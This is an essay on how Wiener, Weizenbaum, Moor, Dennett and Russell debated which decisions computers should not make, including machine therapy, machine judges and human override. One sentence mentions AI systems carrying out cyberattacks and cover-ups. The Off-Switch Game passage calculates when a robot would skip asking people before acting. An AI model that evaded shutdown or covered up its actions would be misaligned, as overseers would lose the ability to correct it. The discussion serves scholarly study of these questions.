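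Moor used MYCIN against Weizenbaum's claim that a computer always decides on unacceptable bases. Weizenbaum never made clear whether "bases" meant the program's internal workings or the reasons it could give. If he meant the reasons, Moor argued, then a computer might one day justify a verdict with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and people could examine these as they would examine a judge's opinion. This is a good reply as long as the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it actually used. If a program reached its verdict in some other way and then generated an impressive opinion to justify it, people would still be dealing with the authorless system Weizenbaum described.

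It is harder to find Buchanan's willing manager than to build a program that explains itself. Moor himself feared that economic pressure would discourage people from asking how competent a computer is. He imagined a company announcing that the computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the employees with the least seniority. Moor also doubted that people should always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, he thought there would be a strong moral case for not letting them.

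Weizenbaum never answered Buchanan's review. Stanford was preparing a memo of the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan, and invited him to respond. In a message of September 22, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that he found the review too deep for a quick reply and did not expect to have time for a careful one. He let his reply to McCarthy's review stand because McCarthy did not seem inclined to change the review.

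His book suggests he might have replied that explanations and overrides address the 1972 complaint, that nobody can argue with the machine, but not the complaint about respect, understanding and love. A doctor can question MYCIN's choice of antibiotic and prescribe a different one, but a grieving patient who talks every week to a program that explains itself perfectly is still not talking to someone who has grieved.

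### If machine therapy cures people

McCarthy remarked that if a task should not be done at all, computers should not do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. He later made this his minimum rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". But the rule does not exclude machine therapy, because both men thought that people should sometimes practice psychotherapy, so Weizenbaum needed another reason why a computer should not do something that a person may do.

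Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what it did to the patient and the surgeon. He wrote that surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into a living body, but that many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that a computer therapist would lead patients to see themselves as objects too, and he could not call that a cure in any reasonable sense.

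This came from his view of therapy. In the book he wrote that he had thought a helper had to take part in the other person's experience of a problem and come to understand it largely through empathy. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry adds that Weizenbaum worried that pretending sympathy turns an encounter that could have changed both people into an alienating one.

Lederberg questioned this view in a paragraph about therapy that he added to his revised *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He argued that patients in therapy have to do most of the understanding themselves, and that a machine might help them do so much as a book does. He was skeptical about machine therapy but would not dismiss it without evidence,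 and in 1976 he had only speculation and anecdotes.

The lobotomy comparison supports Weizenbaum's case less than he thought. It shows that a treatment can remove a symptom and still do terrible damage, but a more thorough examination of the patient would find that damage. McCarthy could reply that he meant a cure without that kind of damage. Weizenbaum also believed that machine therapy would spread a picture of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture", a claim that does not depend on harm to any particular patient.

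Lederberg doubted that history supported Weizenbaum's belief that people who see others as machines will treat them as machines. He thought Weizenbaum's experience of Nazi Germany had colored this belief. The worst tyrannies, he wrote, including the Nazis, had been quite sure that life contains some unique vital force, and believed that their own people had more of it. These examples show that people can commit atrocities without a mechanistic view of human beings, but they don't show that such a view is harmless.

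A clinical trial could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could randomly assign 300 depressed people to a therapy program, a human therapist or a waiting list, and compare their symptoms after six months. If the program's patients recovered as well as the therapist's, that would answer Lederberg's question about whether machine therapy works. To address his question about confusion, the researchers could ask the patients whether they thought that anything had understood them. The trial could also test part of Weizenbaum's case. He feared that machine therapy "necessarily" makes patients see themselves as objects, so a group of patients who finished it with their self-respect intact would count heavily against him.

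Reports of harm would support a narrower conclusion. If a chatbot encouraged a patient's suicidal thoughts, that would be a strong reason to withdraw it and would show that the chatbot did not meet McCarthy's condition, "if it cures people." It would not establish that computers should never do therapy, because a later program might not make the same mistake, and human therapists harm patients too.

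Such a trial cannot measure the harm to human culture, because the patients in all the groups live in the same culture. If people gradually came to expect less of one another because a program was always available to listen, the patients on the waiting list would too.

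## Where the two part, and how later writers cite them

Wiener and Weizenbaum both worried about military computers. On most other tasks only one of them took a position.

| Task | Wiener | Weizenbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | A machine trained on a war game may sacrifice the country to win on points | A programming error could launch missiles |
| War planning | Needs an expert critic, and for atomic war none exists | Nobody can explain or answer for the Pentagon's programs |
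| Medical diagnosis | A machine may pick out facts; a doctor should complete the diagnosis | Not addressed in general; questioned for psychiatric interviews |
| Translation | A machine proposes versions; an expert chooses and corrects | Not addressed as a task to withhold |
| Psychotherapy | Not addressed | No, even if symptoms improve |
| Judging in court | Not addressed | No, even if the verdict is correct |

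Outside the military cases, comparing the two means applying each man's principle to a task he did not discuss. In a passage quoted by Front Porch Republic, Weizenbaum granted that a computer could interview people applying for help at a psychiatric clinic and produce a profile of each, with charts, graphs and commentary. He asked whether it was "appropriate to delegate this hitherto human function to a machine." Suppose a clinic installs such a program, and a psychiatrist goes over every profile with the patient before deciding on treatment. Wiener would have little to object to, since this is roughly how he wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines. Weizenbaum would probably still object, because a frightened person seeking help would have had to describe their troubles to a machine first.

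### What they disagreed about and what they shared

Wiener set conditions on how people use machines, while Weizenbaum wanted to prohibit some uses. But Wiener's conditions rule out letting a machine start an atomic war as long as nobody is qualified to check it, and Weizenbaum sometimes argued only that people should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

A better machine could remove most of the limits Wiener set. If the Microsoft system that outscored physicians on difficult cases did as well with real patients, he would have a reason to reconsider the doctor's part in diagnosis. A better machine would not give Weizenbaum a reason to reconsider the judge's part in a trial, because he held that the relevant issues are "neither technological nor even mathematical; they are ethical" (quoted in *Judging Computation*). Test scores cannot refute this position, but its supporters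 cannot use them to defend it either.

They also disagreed about what the harm is. In Wiener's examples, a machine produces a result that nobody wanted, such as a bankrupt factory or a ruined country. Weizenbaum thought a computer therapist could harm patients even while their symptoms improved, because the patients would come to see themselves as objects.

Wiener cared about what work does to people. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he called it degrading to give people repetitive factory work that uses almost none of their brains, but that is a reason to give the work to a machine. In a passage from *God and Golem, Inc.* that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" and that using machines would place "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He thought people needed these qualities to prevent bad results, whereas Weizenbaum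 feared that people would lose such qualities even if the results were good.

Both men believed that machines help people escape responsibility. Wiener expected the official who starts an atomic war to soothe his conscience by leaving the decision to a device. Weizenbaum suspected that the people who build the devices escape responsibility too. A programmer who believes that a system is coming anyway need not ask whether he should build it. Loeb quotes Weizenbaum calling this myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

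### Critics from inside the field

Many later writers place Weizenbaum in a tradition of critics, including Wiener, who used their scientific standing to question computing. Loeb (2021) cites Mitcham, Bynum, Fleischman, Frischmann and Selinger, Gill, Nadin, and Natale and Treré for this view. The title of Fleischman's 2015 article against autonomous weapons begins "Just Say 'No!'", which recalls Weizenbaum's plea to scientists at the end of his book. The list shows that readers find the two men alike, but not that Weizenbaum got his ideas from Wiener or that every author on it discusses both at length.

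An essay that Longreads excerpted in 2023 groups Weizenbaum with two later critics, Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who had worked at Google, because all three thought the technology could be toxic. It acknowledges that prominent researchers disagree about which risks matter most. Wiener and Weizenbaum disagreed too, so calling someone a "critic from inside the field" tells us little about what that person would forbid.

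The label can also hide the differences between Weizenbaum's arguments. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as decisions he would have kept from computers, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. Its example is that someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Weizenbaum made this argument in 1972. It is the closest of his arguments to Wiener's, and it suits battlefield planning. But he would have objected to a machine judge even if it could explain every verdict perfectly.

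### Moor's answer to Weizenbaum

Moor wrote his 1979 article partly against Weizenbaum and did not discuss Wiener, but he divided tasks much as Wiener had. He distinguished decisions with clear standards from decisions with fuzzy ones. A horse either wins or loses, so a bettor who keeps picking winners does not need to explain his choices. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are "correct", so evaluating the grading requires looking at the reasons for each grade. Wiener wanted a human expert involved wherever nobody could define success exactly, while Moor thought a computer might decide competently there too if its justifications held up.

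Moor then considered and rejected three rules for limiting computers. One would reserve for people any decision they want to make, but he thought people should give up a medical decision if a computer could save many more lives. Another would reserve for people any decision they make better than computers do. Moor replied that some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so dull or dangerous that it may be worth accepting somewhat worse decisions to spare people from it.

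The remaining rule would forbid any decision that people cannot override. Moor's case for denying people control of safe computer-driven cars can be reconciled with Wiener's wish for a handle in an automatic car if engineers keep the handle until the cars have a long safety record. Moor was talking about cars with such a record, and Wiener about a car's first trial. Wiener would also want someone to check that the roads had not changed since the record was compiled.

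Moor concluded that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Deborah Johnson, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), argues that these decisions cannot be separated from the ones computers make, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. A program might have to send its only ambulance to either an 80-year-old, who would then have a 60% chance of survival, or a 30-year-old, who would have a 50% chance. Maximizing lives saved favors the older patient and maximizing years of life favors the younger, so the program cannot choose without some priority between these aims.

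Moor could reply that the programmers set the priority and the computer only applied it. That reply works if somebody did set the priority. Samuel's checkers program, which Moor used to show that computers make decisions, adjusted the weights of its own aims as it played. If the ambulance program learned in the same way, it might come to favor younger patients without anyone deciding that it should.

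Moor thought people remained responsible when they delegated decisions to computers. He pointed out that nobody can sue a computer, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is and why they should use it instead of a person. *In Honor of James Moor*, a 2025 retrospective, credits his 1979 article with identifying issues that still define the discussion of AI. The retrospective's approach relies on *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is closer to Weizenbaum's idea of judgment than to Moor's tests of competence.

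### Dennett and Russell

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses both men in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019). The essay is a version of his chapter for *Possible Minds*, a collection that took Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. Dennett quotes Wiener's remark that machines, "though helpless by themselves", may help some people increase their control over everyone else. He concludes that people are making tools rather than colleagues, and should use political and legal measures to keep it that way.

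Dennett cites Weizenbaum for ELIZA, as proof that a shallow program can persuade people they are having a heart-to-heart conversation, but does not mention his case against machine judges and therapists. Dennett also repeats the story that dismay at ELIZA first made Weizenbaum a critic, although Weizenbaum was already calling computers dangerous in 1965. In an earlier essay, for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Dennett misdated ELIZA to the early 1970s and used it to warn against crediting machines with too much understanding. He added that people must not let their own cognitive skills decline.

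Dennett proposes treating humanlike touches in software as false advertising, and licensing the operators of powerful systems as governments license pharmacists. To get a license, an operator would have to find the system's weaknesses, in a kind of reversed Turing test. This would improve Wiener's scheme, which needs a competent human critic but offers no way to identify one. But an operator who can find a system's general weaknesses may still be wrong to overrule it in a particular case. Dennett expected that even experts would have good reason to trust their tools' judgments over their own.

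His reliance on the word "helpless" has held up less well. He took it to mean that the machines were not agents at all, and wrote that they did not *yet* have goals or strategies that would let them go beyond their data. That is hard to reconcile with the cyberattacks and cover-ups by AI systems that Anthropic's interpretability team discussed in 2026.

AI safety writers usually cite Wiener's 1960 article, in which he was less reassuring about machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the title of his chapter in *Possible Minds*, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's warning, which he also quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell takes from Wiener the idea that a machine pursuing a badly specified goal is dangerous because people cannot state everything they care about. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain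 about what people want and learn it from their behavior.

This responds to the difficulty Wiener left open, that designers cannot specify a purpose safely without foreseeing every danger. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) explains why such a machine might let people stop it. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out some papers. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will stop the robot in the bad case. A robot certain about the owner's wishes would gain nothing by asking.

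The calculation assumes that the owner makes the right choice. If the owner does so only 60% of the time, asking is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the owner is less reliable than that, the robot does better without asking. Russell's approach therefore depends on a competent critic, as Wiener's does.

Safety writers sometimes cite Weizenbaum. The third edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010), cites him for the fear that AI will lead people to think of themselves as automata, and for his warning that speech recognition could lead to widespread wiretapping. But few AI safety texts from 2025 and 2026 seem to cite both men. This is probably because alignment researchers ask how to make delegation safe, and Wiener stated that problem directly in his warning. Weizenbaum's main question would remain even if alignment research succeeded.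 Writers outside the field still ask it. In 2025, for example, Front Porch Republic used Weizenbaum to discuss people who prefer a machine's company.

### Lewis Mumford and the 1972 quotation

Loeb accepts that Wiener influenced Weizenbaum but thinks the scientific tradition alone cannot explain him. He places Weizenbaum among social critics of technology, above all Lewis Mumford, a historian of cities and machines. Mumford described modern society as a "megamachine" whose parts are human beings, held together by the "myth" that science and technology can solve every human problem.

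There is substantial evidence that Mumford influenced Weizenbaum. In his preface, Weizenbaum thanks Mumford for reading the whole manuscript and credits him with the thought that it sometimes matters for a scientist to say what humanists "have been shouting for ages". Early in the book, he lists thinkers who had expressed grave concern about the march of science and technology. As Loeb quotes it, the list contains Mumford, Arendt, Ellul, Roszak, Comfort and Boulding, but not Wiener. Weizenbaum also wrote to Mumford for years, and in one letter compared himself to a lost sailor who relies on a lighthouse's beam long before he becomes its keeper. In another, he reported that McCarthy had accused him of learning his writing style from Mumford and had been puzzled when Weizenbaum seemed so pleased.

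Letters like these are better evidence of friendship and encouragement than of where an argument came from. Mumford's replies have not survived, and the earliest letter Loeb quotes dates from August 1972, three months after the *Science* article that quoted Wiener. Wiener had died in 1964, so there could be no comparable letters to him.

The 1972 article is better evidence because Weizenbaum used both Wiener's and Mumford's ideas in it. He quoted Wiener and, according to Loeb, drew on Mumford's myth of the machine when he argued that people had given up to technology "the very duty to formulate questions". The point he took from Wiener concerns programs that nobody understands in time, but Mumford's applies even to a program that everyone understands, and it leads more directly to Weizenbaum's 1976 book.

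The political philosopher Hannah Arendt probably contributed as well. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry traces Weizenbaum's contrast between judgment and calculation to her account of American policy makers. Weizenbaum quoted her as saying that they "did not judge; they calculated".

### Rosenberg's thesis on incomprehensible systems

A master's thesis completed at MIT in January 1980 also links the two men. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) examined why people trust systems they cannot understand. Weizenbaum supervised the thesis, and she thanked him for inspiring it.

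Rosenberg argued that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. People who depend on a system they cannot follow must either redo its work themselves or accept its output uncritically. She doubted that better programming methods would solve this, because they make programs clearer without showing whether a computer was the right solution to the original problem.

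Rosenberg quoted both Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint about lost responsibility and *God and Golem, Inc.*, where Wiener observed that people judge the success of many activities by criteria that are "far from easy" to reduce to formal rules. She added in brackets that such a reduction is usually not possible, which moved her from Wiener's position toward Weizenbaum's. If the reduction is only difficult, a better machine may one day do without its human critic, but not if the reduction is impossible.

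The thesis does not show that Weizenbaum introduced Rosenberg to Wiener's book, or that he approved of the addition. Her bibliography lists nine works by Weizenbaum, two by Mumford and one by Wiener. When she discussed how people might regain control, she turned to Mumford, who had proposed cutting back the whole technological system until it allowed human alternatives and human intervention.
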